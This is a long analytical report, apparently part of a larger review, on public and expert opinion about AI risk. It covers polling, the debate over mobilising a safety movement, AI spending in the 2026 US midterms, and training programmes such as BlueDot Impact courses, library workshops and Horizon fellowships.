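People who agreed rarely changed what they did. Many asked how they could contribute, but some wanted to relabel their existing research as safety work. A doctoral student who needs publications takes a risk by moving to a subject that reviewers may consider unserious. Hobbhahn eventually stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers worked on AI safety, then suggested projects close to what the listener already did.

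Hobbhahn both held the conversations and judged their success, and often the other person had chosen to come over and ask. Hobbhahn and Gates nevertheless agree about technical material, and many of Hobbhahn's listeners thought that AI is a tool and will do what people want, which is the intuition behind Field's tool cluster. Both accounts predate the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are better evidence of how researchers react to an unfamiliar argument than of what researchers believe now.

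### A worried public

Surveys of the public mostly measure how people feel about AI. In a late 2026 poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

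Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac ran the poll after well-publicised warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figures.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys to see how much the results depended on the questions, and found that more people were negative than positive about AI in every one. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. In 2021, people who were more concerned outnumbered those who were more excited by only about two to one, although Pew's question then included a short definition of AI.

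Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random and left out online panels that anyone can join, because such panels can produce very inaccurate results. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%.

Surveys of other groups or with other methods have also found concern about AI. In Britain, *UK Compass* found that 69% of adults were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) gave a milder picture of the United States, finding people ambivalent, with both positive feeling and concern rising.

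Widespread concern about AI does not mean that most people expect a catastrophe. Roser reads the Quinnipiac result as showing that 73% of Americans believe AI could threaten human survival, but someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably be very concerned, and someone who has never thought about it might choose "somewhat concerned" because that sounds sensible.

People's opinions about what to do also depend on the options a poll offers. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing it down. Many supporters of a pause may just want more caution and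 choose the strongest form a pollster offers.

The public also worries about different things from specialists. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans about a list of 20 possible harms. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), 64% worried about jobs, 56% about becoming unable to think without AI and 52% about misinformation. Crime, surveillance and terrorism each worried more people than AI acting on its own did. Hobbhahn's academics also found deliberate misuse much more plausible than unintended harm, so some people with technical training share the public's emphasis on misuse.

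Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press for its report on the October poll, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots try to kill everybody, and said that people relate to it, but he did not know where AI was "going to land". A pollster would count him as concerned about AI without recording why.

### Different expectations

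The public and AI company staff disagree more about what AI will do soon than about what it can do today. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and American adults largely the same questions, and found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

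A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that it sampled 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and that the two groups judged AI's present abilities similarly. Sacher and colleagues also found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The groups seem to reason about the economy in much the same way but start from different forecasts about AI.

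These questions did not test knowledge of AI safety, and Anthropic's employees are not neutral forecasters, since they chose to work on AI and their company benefits if people expect a great deal from it. The gap still matters for outreach, because most arguments about loss of control concern systems more capable than today's. Someone who doubts that such systems will exist by 2030 may understand the argument and still put off worrying about it, much as 42% of Field's experts thought AGI too distant to worry about.

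### A low place among other problems

The salience of AI is harder to measure than concern about it, and the main evidence predates the polls of late 2026. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to mobilise the public about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. They argue from this ranking and a message test that campaigners should talk about familiar harms.

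Seismic Foundation's press release for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) interprets the survey more hopefully. It describes concern about AI as close to becoming mainstream, because people expect AI to worsen many things they already care about. 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships, and 57% about mass unemployment. This may be consistent with AI ranking near the bottom of people's list of concerns, since a parent who fears that a chatbot will become her son's closest friend may count that as a worry about children or mental health.

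The reported fall in concern about loss of control, from 67% to 36%, does not match what Seismic has published about its survey. The press release does not mention a fall, and Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe concern as "holding steady" at around 60%. A single round of interviews in June 2025 could not have measured a fall by itself. The claim that concern held steady is also rough, because it compares polls by different organisations, but the reported fall should be quoted only if it can be traced to two surveys that asked the same question.

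Search data also suggest that public attention to AI safety is low. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite a statement on extinction risk in 2023, an open letter calling for a pause and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. People may worry about something without searching for it, but few searched even though the statement, letter and summit drew heavy news coverage.

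The October 2026 AP-NORC poll cannot show whether AI has since moved up the list. Respondents could call any number of government priorities important, so they did not have to choose between AI and, say, the cost of housing. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. AI had become more political by then. Fortune reports that data centres featured prominently in major races before the midterm elections, but a voter can oppose a data centre without having thought about losing control of AI.

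### What the polls leave untested

None of these polls tested what the public knows about AI safety, though some results could be mistaken for evidence of that knowledge. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, 85% were concerned about a loss of human oversight and only 5% called themselves unfamiliar with the topic. It is unlikely that 95% of the public had studied this topic when a third of Field's AI experts had at most heard of the closely related alignment problem. Respondents could answer from the ordinary meaning of the words, since people can see why losing oversight of a machine might be bad without knowing how it could happen.

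Offering an "I don't know" option helps a little to separate opinions from guesses. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included a "not sure" option in February 2026. While 16% chose it, 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. Most people who hold this view do not seem to be guessing because they had to answer, though they may be sure of it for reasons that have little to do with how AI systems work.

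Answers in people's own words are more revealing. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) drew on polling of more than 10,000 Americans, two-thirds of whom did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors, and too little control and regulation. These are sensible reasons, and all are safety concerns on the broad definition of AI safety. But a person could give any of them while mistakenly believing that programmers write a model's goals by hand.

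Researchers could test understanding directly by asking whether a model that passed every test before release might behave differently afterwards, or why a system with no fear of death might still resist shutdown. Asking machine-learning experts the same questions could also help distinguish understanding of the ideas from knowledge of the terms in Field's survey. Lawmakers would need a separate study because a national poll includes too few of them. The evidence about their familiarity with AI comes largely from people who brief them, such as the campaign group ControlAI.

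Better knowledge might not make the public more worried. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, but can also be more concerned about certain risks or uses. As with Field's experts, these comparisons cannot show how much people's views come from what they know and how much from their reasons for learning it.

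## The case for and against involving people outside the field

Involving outsiders in AI safety can mean three different things. The field could recruit economists, lawyers and other professionals, perhaps hundreds of them, to work on its problems. It could inform the people who make decisions about AI, their advisers and the journalists they read, perhaps a thousand or so people in all. Or it could mobilise the public, perhaps millions of people, so that politicians would lose votes by ignoring the subject. A good argument for one of these may not support the others.

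*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) is mainly about informing policymakers. Its author, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. The author treats public pressure as a separate route and does not judge which is better. The estimate is based on the author's own meetings with officials. CeSIA itself works to inform policymakers, and the author tells readers to discount the estimate accordingly.

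### What other professions could add

The usual argument for recruiting outsiders is that AI safety lacks expertise that other professions have. A LessWrong post on non-technical professionals argues that economists understand how incentives affect companies, policy specialists can compare ways to regulate, and writers and artists can reach people who don't read technical papers. One of its suggestions is to make developers partly liable for any harm their systems cause.

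Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on extra safety tests before it releases a model, and the tests would lower the chance of the model causing $100 million of damage to other people from 5% to 1%. The expected damage would fall from $5 million to $1 million, a reduction worth twice the cost of the tests. But if the victims bear the damage, the developer saves $2 million by skipping the tests. It gains from testing only if it has to pay for more than half of the damage.

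An economist would then ask whether the developer could pay. A company with $30 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the tests save it only 4% of $30 million, or $1.2 million. It will skip them even if the law makes it fully liable. Governments often require companies in other industries to carry insurance for this reason. A lawyer would ask how often victims could prove which system had harmed them. If they could do so in 40% of cases, the tests would save even a rich developer only $1.6 million. Liability rules also can't deter developers from risking a disaster that would leave nobody to sue.

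Economists and lawyers already know all of this, but they would need a safety researcher to tell them whether 5% and 1% are plausible, and nobody can currently estimate such figures well. The example is a good argument for collaboration but a weaker one for recruiting many people. A few consultations might be enough, and the LessWrong post names no problem that an outsider solved after safety researchers had failed.

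Some useful measures don't need further expertise, so involving more economists would do little to get them adopted. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen the orders for dangerous sequences. CeSIA's head points out that experts have recommended this for years and that even the American government's AI Action Plan mentions it, yet it is still not mandatory.

The LessWrong post also lists drawbacks of recruiting. Established professionals may have no interest in AI safety, and those who join may be less open to radical ideas. A larger community would be harder to coordinate, and its members would disagree more. To reduce these risks, the post suggests screening people carefully and inviting only the qualified and reliable. Such screening would bring back the gatekeeping that made the field insular and would tend to keep out the people most likely to disagree.

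### A say for people who bear the risk

Another argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* appeals to something like it when it objects that existing plans for superintelligence proceed "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically".

Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for people who make content about AI safety, gave Transformer a more personal version of this argument. Singh grew up in India and doubts that a field with few people from such places will produce solutions that benefit them, asking "how do you know how I feel?" Researchers could test part of this claim by checking whether broader consultation turns up harms that specialists missed. But someone who believes as a matter of principle that people should have a say would want them consulted even if it made policy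 no better.

AI developers have largely written their own rules for severe risks. Aviation regulators, by contrast, got their powers from legislatures, and voters can replace the legislators. This difference weakens one objection to involving outsiders in AI safety, which is that passengers don't vote on how engineers test aircraft and few mind.

The all-affected principle is less helpful in deciding how to give people a say. The risk is global, so a movement of American voters would leave out most of the people it affects. The few professionals the field recruits would speak only for themselves. Informing legislators fits representative government fairly well, provided they also learn what their constituents think. Mobilising the public gives a say to those who take part, who may not be representative. Having a say also includes the right to accept the risk. A woman with an incurable disease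 may want AI to develop faster in the hope of a treatment, and the principle gives no grounds for saying she is wrong.

### Money and votes

Alex McCoy, a political organiser, makes a more practical argument for mobilising. He ran the left-wing coalition at Humans First, an advocacy group, in early 2026 and has since helped to found its successor, Irreplaceable. He told Transformer that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money and political influence by persuasion alone, and need allies with constituencies of their own. He thinks Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the result.

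Industry has better access to officials. According to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cited by CeSIA's head, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. But better access doesn't guarantee that industry gets what it wants, and the European Union still adopted its AI Act the following year.

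Political scientists have found that public opinion matters less when few people are paying attention. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on this research to argue that, without large-scale mobilisation, American policy will favour faster AI development. "Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones," according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder.

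Safety groups won some political fights that drew little public attention. From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, which is hostile to these groups, says they first gained influence because academics and companies had little reason to lobby legislators. If so, experts can succeed without public backing as long as nobody organises against them. That lack of opposition ended when the industry began to fund political campaigns.

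The best early evidence for McCoy's view is a 2025 vote in which 99 senators removed a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill before Congress. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie who disagrees with McCoy, credits the result to real public opposition, which the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had channelled. Voters' anger seems to have beaten the industry, but AI safety groups had not organised most of it. The vote is therefore stronger evidence that constituencies matter than that specialists should try to build one.

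### Criticism from outside

Outsiders might also notice mistakes that members of a close community share. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers the public treats as experts and includes in political debate. A field that defines itself narrowly can therefore exclude its critics without answering them. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* similarly complained in 2023 that a well-funded AI safety community was increasingly setting the terms of debate.

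However, critics need a clearly stated argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they want to engage with people who think their work will destroy the world, but that "there is no standard argument to respond to". They write for Mechanize, an AI company, and have a business interest in rejecting the argument. But their complaint is reasonable, because specialists have made the case for AI risk across many years of forum posts, and a critic who refutes one version will hear that the real argument is somewhere else.

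Insiders criticise each other, sometimes harshly, but they may not question an assumption that everyone in the community had to accept to join. This is a good reason to recruit people who are unconvinced, or to pay independent critics. It is a much weaker reason to mobilise the public, since a campaign mainly attracts people who already agree with it and has little use for members who doubt its central claim.

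### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published a book about superintelligence for general readers, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warned against what he saw as a growing effort to build a popular movement. He objects to mobilising the public, particularly when donors and organisations deliberately try to create a movement. He does not object to informing officials, which he thinks experts do well.

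He argues that a movement's supporters commit themselves to a specific demand and may see any change to it as betrayal. But useful AI policy has to change often because the technology does. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but there is no comparable way to tell whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

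Leicht expects such a movement to drift towards causes that rally people more easily, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies. He compares it to the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives behind a single demand but, he says, could not carry them on to other issues. The example is debatable, since much of that coalition later regrouped under the same leader with new demands about migration.

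He thinks a failed movement would be worse than none. Politicians take public support seriously when it looks spontaneous. If they discover that donors built a campaign, they may dismiss its genuine support too. Opponents could also blame careful experts for what the most extreme protesters say. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates if people see the two as clearly separate, but AI safety's experts and activists often share funders.

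Leicht would rather see narrow groups that each represent a particular constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups could give politicians a reason to act on AI without explaining loss of control. But somebody else would still have to make the case about loss of control.

Some of what Leicht feared has happened. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and prevent it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes safety as "a very junior partner" in the coalition behind such bills. Sanders talked about extinction at length when announcing the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes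 and electricity costs.

Opponents have also accused activists of faking popular support. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan attack published by dossier.today, calls Humans First a vehicle that effective altruists built to reach conservatives. The article shows that opponents make this accusation, but not that it is true or that politicians believe it.

Experts have also had to distance themselves from activists. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He later expressed regret for the language. In April 2026, police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had reportedly posted on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

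Supporters of mobilising reply that holding back would not leave a calm discussion among experts. *A political movement will save us from extinction*, by the founder of a new campaign group, argues that "The populist movement is happening regardless." Transformer adds that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in Seismic's 2025 poll, so joining a coalition may be the only way to get it considered. If both are right, Leicht's warning about capture is somewhat weaker, because specialists who stay away would not protect the subject from capture and would have less influence over what the coalition demands. His warning about credibility would still apply to those who join.

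### The American midterms as a test

The November 2026 general election was the first in which both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on a campaign as long as they do not coordinate with the candidate. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the main groups by who funded them and what they wanted.

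| Group | Backers | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president | One light federal law in place of state laws | Lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |
| Public First | Mainly Anthropic | Binding rules for advanced AI, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

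Gage counts eleven defeats for the last two groups, but both opposed the same Ohio senator. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) separately reports that super PACs for the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First described the result as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

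The results support McCoy's argument less than they appear to. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, and most of the industry's losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway, as Gage warns. Both sides also had money behind them. By her figures, the AI industry's super PACs spent $27.9 million, while those that favoured safety or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million. Much of the larger sum traces back to Anthropic, itself an AI company.

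Local votes on data centres are better evidence of public feeling, because voters were deciding on the issue directly. They went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures. Those votes concerned land, electricity and water as well as AI, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone had mobilised for AI safety. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This suggests that the subject has become more important to voters since 2025, though the question named the issue and combined two things that people may oppose for different reasons.

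Public anger affected how politicians and companies behaved, and politicians evidently did not dismiss it as fake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. An analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

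Those advertisements also give reason to worry that AI safety will become a partisan cause. Public First backed candidates from both parties to prevent this, but those who reached Congress were mainly Democrats. Humans First also tried to unite the two sides, but drew criticism from both. Conservatives called it a front for effective altruists, while Spitfire News attacked it from the left for praising Senator Blackburn, whose bill on children's online safety the outlet sees as a threat to transgender young people. A partisan cause can still win, as this one did in 2026, but the next majority may repeal any resulting laws. The main reason to think partisanship is avoidable is that Republican voters are also concerned about AI.

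In Britain, LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) takes extreme risks seriously but predicts that public pressure will make AI policy "more reactive", with politicians following shifts in public mood.

### Alfour's reply

Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's campaign to brief lawmakers, thinks specialists worry too much about looking respectable. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he argues that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Many experts told ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of these subjects, and some advised it to campaign on current issues. ControlAI raised these subjects anyway, and more than 100 British lawmakers have backed its campaign.

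Alfour uses the term "spectre" for a pattern in which specialists keep finding sensible alternatives to saying plainly what they fear. They test models, study neural networks or write policy papers that leave out extinction. Alfour says the field therefore warned the public and its leaders about ten years too late. Alfour attributes the pattern to unease, a taste for clever plans and close ties to AI companies, but barely mentions the fear of setting off an AI race, which gave some specialists a better reason for silence.

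CeSIA's head gives a first-hand account of a joint submission to an international consultation, prepared by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The organisations feared that officials would stop reading if the text named a risk the officials disagreed with, so the final version named none. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. The same post reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation contained the word "takeover", and that fewer than 1% discussed extinction or similar outcomes. These figures are weaker evidence for Alfour's argument, because most of the organisations that wrote in were probably not hiding a fear of extinction and may never have had one.

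One weakness of Alfour's theory is that if every project other than ControlAI's counts as avoidance, no project could be evidence against it. A researcher may test models because she thinks the results will help prevent a disaster, and a critic in the comments pointed out that a politician who backed ControlAI's campaign had relied heavily in a speech on Apollo Research's experiments showing worrying behaviour by AI systems.

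Alfour and CeSIA's head have similar aims but disagree about how hard it is to persuade officials. Alfour calls persuasion the easiest step, because lawmakers naturally care about staying alive. CeSIA's head thinks a single meeting achieves almost nothing and that officials need to hear the same message from several independent people. The US Congress fits the second view better. By the CeSIA post's count, 40 current members have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but only about three push for safety even when it is somewhat to their own disadvantage. Another commenter told Alfour that information may be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that a law that costs companies a great deal of money requires persuasion.

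Alfour's evidence is mostly about informing politicians, so it does not refute Leicht, who criticises mobilising. They do disagree about what an expert should say in meetings with politicians. Alfour thinks that people who work on AI policy and believe in the risk of extinction are being dishonest unless they make that belief clear. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees and adds that listeners notice when a speaker gives arguments that aren't the real ones. CeSIA's head is less strict and would sometimes leave the full argument out of a first meeting if a recommendation could succeed without it.

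### What evidence could settle

Fairly cheap studies could settle some of these disagreements. ControlAI approaches politicians by email, so it could mention extinction in a random half of its messages and compare how many politicians in each half agree to meet. Researchers could show legislative staff the same campaign letter with and without the name of its main donor, to test whether they discount support that donors helped to create. To measure crowding out, someone could track AI bills over several years and see how often provisions on loss of control survive once unions and environmental groups join the negotiations. Whether outside professionals improve safety policy is harder to test, but the organizations that employ them could at least record which proposals changed because of these professionals.

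The probability of a catastrophe is a factual question, but evidence may not settle it in time. The policy writer Dean Ball fears that early regulation will lock in bad rules. CeSIA's head responds that doing nothing is far more dangerous than early regulation if the chance of an AI takeover is close to one in two, and attributes most of the disagreement to Ball's lower estimate of that chance.

Other disagreements would remain whatever a study found. If the email experiment found that mentioning extinction halved the number of meetings, Leicht would have a good reason to advise against it, but Alfour could still say that leaving it out is dishonest. If public involvement made AI laws slightly worse, someone who believes in the all-affected principle might still support it because it gives people a say. And a voter who wants Congress to deal with her electricity bill before the risk of extinction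 may know all the facts and give more weight to the people who are struggling now.

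## Courses, workshops and career programmes for working professionals

People with full-time jobs can learn about AI safety through a ninety-minute session in a public library, 25 hours of online study, a weekend programme in California or a year in a newsroom. The shorter programmes mostly aim to inform people, and the longer ones to move them into new work. For all of them, it is much easier to count participants than to work out what those people would have done without the programme.

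### BlueDot Impact's courses

In 2021, according to BlueDot Impact, a few people at Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety but didn't know where to start. They set up reading groups, which grew into the non-profit, and its courses are now a common way into the field. BlueDot Impact's *About us* says more than 10,000 people have taken the courses. It also reports that the organisation has raised $71 million so far and has 20 staff, with plans for 50 within a year. The 10,000 is a running total that includes biosecurity students, so it does not show how many people are studying AI safety there now.

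BlueDot Impact's courses are free. According to its course guide, participants read for two or three hours a week, then meet online for two hours in a group of about eight led by an expert. They can spread this over five weeks or do it in five days at about five hours a day. Beginners usually start with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course open to people of any background, which covers the incentives behind advanced AI, its risks and the ways to contribute. A governance course of the same length would suit a civil servant who wants to add AI to an existing speciality. The 30-hour technical course is for people with some knowledge of how developers train language models.

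Many participants do not finish. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and half completed a project. Of the submitted projects, 56% were rated high-quality, so roughly 28% of participants completed a high-quality project, compared with about 15% in the previous course, in March. These ratings are the closest thing to a test of learning that BlueDot has published, though a busy lawyer could understand the arguments and still have no time for a project.

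BlueDot's most detailed account of careers covers a course its staff ran in early 2022, before the organisation took its present name. They offered places to 342 of 450 applicants and later looked up what those 342 were doing. They estimated that 18 had already worked on AI safety when they joined and that 123 now worked on it roughly full-time. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 85 had wanted to work in it when they applied. The other 20 had planned a different career or no career in particular, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course.

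The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in all. That is about £1,400 for each person who moved into AI safety, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 would be a low price for a change of career, but the estimate depends on BlueDot's own reading of application forms and survey answers. ChatGPT also came out later that year, and some people who had no interest in AI safety in January 2022 would probably have found it by themselves once AI was in the news every day.

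BlueDot Impact now makes a larger claim on its website, that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, objects that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or explain how many graduates it counted or how it counted them. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, more than twice the estimated full-time staff of all AI safety organisations in 2025. Either the 25% describes a much smaller group, such as recent students who completed a course, or it includes many jobs that the staff estimate left out, such as those in biosecurity.

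Whatever the true figure is, 25 hours of reading and discussion cannot fully explain it. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, staff look for promising participants during the course, introduce them to hiring managers and give some of them small grants. BlueDot has awarded $12.6 million in grants so far, including some to people changing careers. A graduate may therefore have found a job because of the course, an introduction, a grant or something else.

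### Ninety minutes in a library

The AI Safety Awareness Foundation, which also calls itself the AI Safety Awareness Project, runs free workshops for people without technical training. It believes that better AI laws begin with better-informed voters, and it does not aim to change anyone's career. It planned workshops in every major American city for 27 April 2025 and appealed for volunteers to run them. Volunteers did not need to know anything about AI, as the group would give them slides, discussion questions and training. Their job was to guide the conversation and make sure everyone got to speak.

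AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety Workshop Series April 27* promised workshops with a short talk, live demonstrations of what AI could do and a forecasting exercise, plus an online session for people who had no workshop nearby. Each workshop lasted 90 minutes. The group called the series its largest so far but has not published attendance figures.

The few numbers available from 2025 are small. Sign-up pages for *Where is AI in 2025 and Where is it Going?* list two people in San Diego, four in Austin and 26 in New York. These are poor counts of attendance, because people could also register elsewhere or walk in, and those who sign up for a free event may not come. Still, they suggest that the workshops reached far fewer people than the phrase "national day of workshops" implies. Interest had grown by 2026, when a New York workshop drew 67 sign-ups and an online one drew 121. The online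 workshop was the first of three, and the last dealt with superintelligence and loss of control.

The group has since put much of its effort into libraries. By January 2026 it had run more than 50 workshops for over 1,000 library users, or about 20 people a workshop, according to AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety & Libraries* (2026), a set of training slides for library staff. Chi Hack Night's *Online* (2026), a listing for a talk by the group's director of partnerships, names six state libraries and the city library systems of Chicago, Seattle and Oakland as partners. In April 2026 the group also held a week of events in Hawaii. The programme in AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety Week O’ahu Events* (2026) included sessions on AI policy, data privacy and AI for kūpuna (elders).

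Training librarians is a sensible way for a small staff to reach more people, because librarians can keep answering questions after the trainers have left. The slides begin with present harms, including energy use, bias, surveillance and misinformation, before turning to systems that might match or exceed people. They explain that developers grow AI systems instead of engineering them, which is the first step an outsider needs to follow the argument about loss of control. They also prepare librarians for common questions, such as whether we can just turn AI off. Many of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey believed that we can.

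Mistakes in the slides will spread in the same way. In one exercise, participants guess when a company will announce the first artificial general intelligence, which the slides define as a system as intelligent as a median human. The answer shown is "December 13, 2027", but the link below it leads to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, a lower standard. Another slide gives a forecast that 85% of Americans will know a target of an AI-enabled scam by the end of 2028, and links to the same Metaculus question, which is not about scams. Librarians who repeat either figure have no easy way to check it.

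The training ends with a feedback survey, but the group has not published the results. One of its speakers, Noah Wilson, has experience with this kind of research, having earlier run a pilot study of how people respond to a few minutes of reading about AI risk. The group has also begun to work with police forces, churches and universities. *Who Gets a Say in AI?*, an invitation to meet its staff at a shared office for safety researchers in Berkeley, complains that the field "talks largely to itself".

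AI Safety Zambia, a much younger group, tried something similar in Lusaka on 28 June 2026, when it held a meetup with the online education company DeepLearning.AI for students, teachers, software developers and creative workers. One co-founder explained how neural networks learn from data, and that chatbots state falsehoods convincingly because they predict likely words and do not check facts. The other introduced alignment, testing and governance, and argued that Africans should help govern the systems that companies elsewhere build and that African schools, hospitals and governments will use.

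The discussion afterwards focused on people's work. A graphic designer worried that beginners would rely on AI before they had learned their craft, and a teacher feared that students would stop thinking critically. More than half of the Americans in Anthropic's large survey had a similar fear, so specialists could already have known about this harm. A creative writer said that safety should include culture and fair representation, as AI ethics researchers have argued for years. The organisers added newcomers to a WhatsApp group and plan further workshops on prompting and on checking AI's answers. They did not report how many people came or test what anyone had learned.

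### Fellowships for particular professions

Other programmes pay people to spend months in a new setting. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places experts on AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. According to a notice from Rutgers, fellows earn between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience, and first take ten weeks of part-time online training. Applicants need no policy background and can be senior in their careers.

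Horizon places people who understand AI in government instead of training civil servants. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for donors, describes the aim as bridging the gap between technical experts and government. An adviser in a Senate office can now ask a knowledgeable colleague about AI without taking a course. Horizon's published figures cover only the fellows, so they don't show how much such advisers learn this way.

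Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement, says that more than 80 fellows have taken up posts since 2022, that another 35 were due to in 2026, and that the placement rate is 100%. Horizon's service is to place the fellows it selects, so that rate mainly shows that it keeps its promise to them. The share of alumni who stay in the field is more informative, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reports that over 90% are in full-time policy and government roles. But this is weak evidence that the fellowship changed their careers, because people who move to Washington for a policy fellowship usually want to work in policy already.

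Evidence of the fellows' influence comes partly from a critical article, Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which reported that some fellows had worked on policy that affected the goals of effective altruists, many of whom support controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Both the article and Horizon's advertisements describe the fellows as having access to important offices, but showing influence would require finding a decision that a fellow changed. The criticism also shows a drawback of these placements, because a legislator who distrusts effective altruism may discount good technical advice from a fellow.

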